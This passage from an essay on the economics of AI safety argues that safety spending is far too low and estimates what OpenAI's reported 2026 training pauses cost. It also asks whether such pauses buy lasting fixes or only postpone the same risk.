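Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment "colossal". The case for spending more than people do now is much stronger than the case for spending 15% of GDP, because it requires only a little of the risk to be separable. An extra $5 billion is about $15 per American. At $10 million a life, it would be worth spending if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 700,000. Even someone who thinks that nearly all the risk is inseparable could believe it would do so, provided the money funded work that wouldn't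 have happened anyway and developers didn't offset the gain by taking more risk.

Spending totals also leave out what companies lose by holding back development, as OpenAI did in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again and would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

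Outsiders can't easily work out what these pauses cost. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to a company's revenue, releasing it two weeks late would cost the company about $380 million, more than seven times the estimate of worldwide safety spending in 2020. Society would lose less than the company, because some customers would buy from a rival and the idle chips could serve existing customers or run safety research. But if the rival were less careful, customers switching to it would cancel some of the reduction in risk.

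The return on a pause depends on how the developer uses the time. If OpenAI used its two weeks to find a lasting fix, the pause was partly an investment in making the risk more separable. If it only waited, it gave up two weeks of benefit to postpone the same risk. The cheapest schedule in Gan's scenario would take about 16 times as long as OpenAI's pause, with all the company's computing power devoted to safety.
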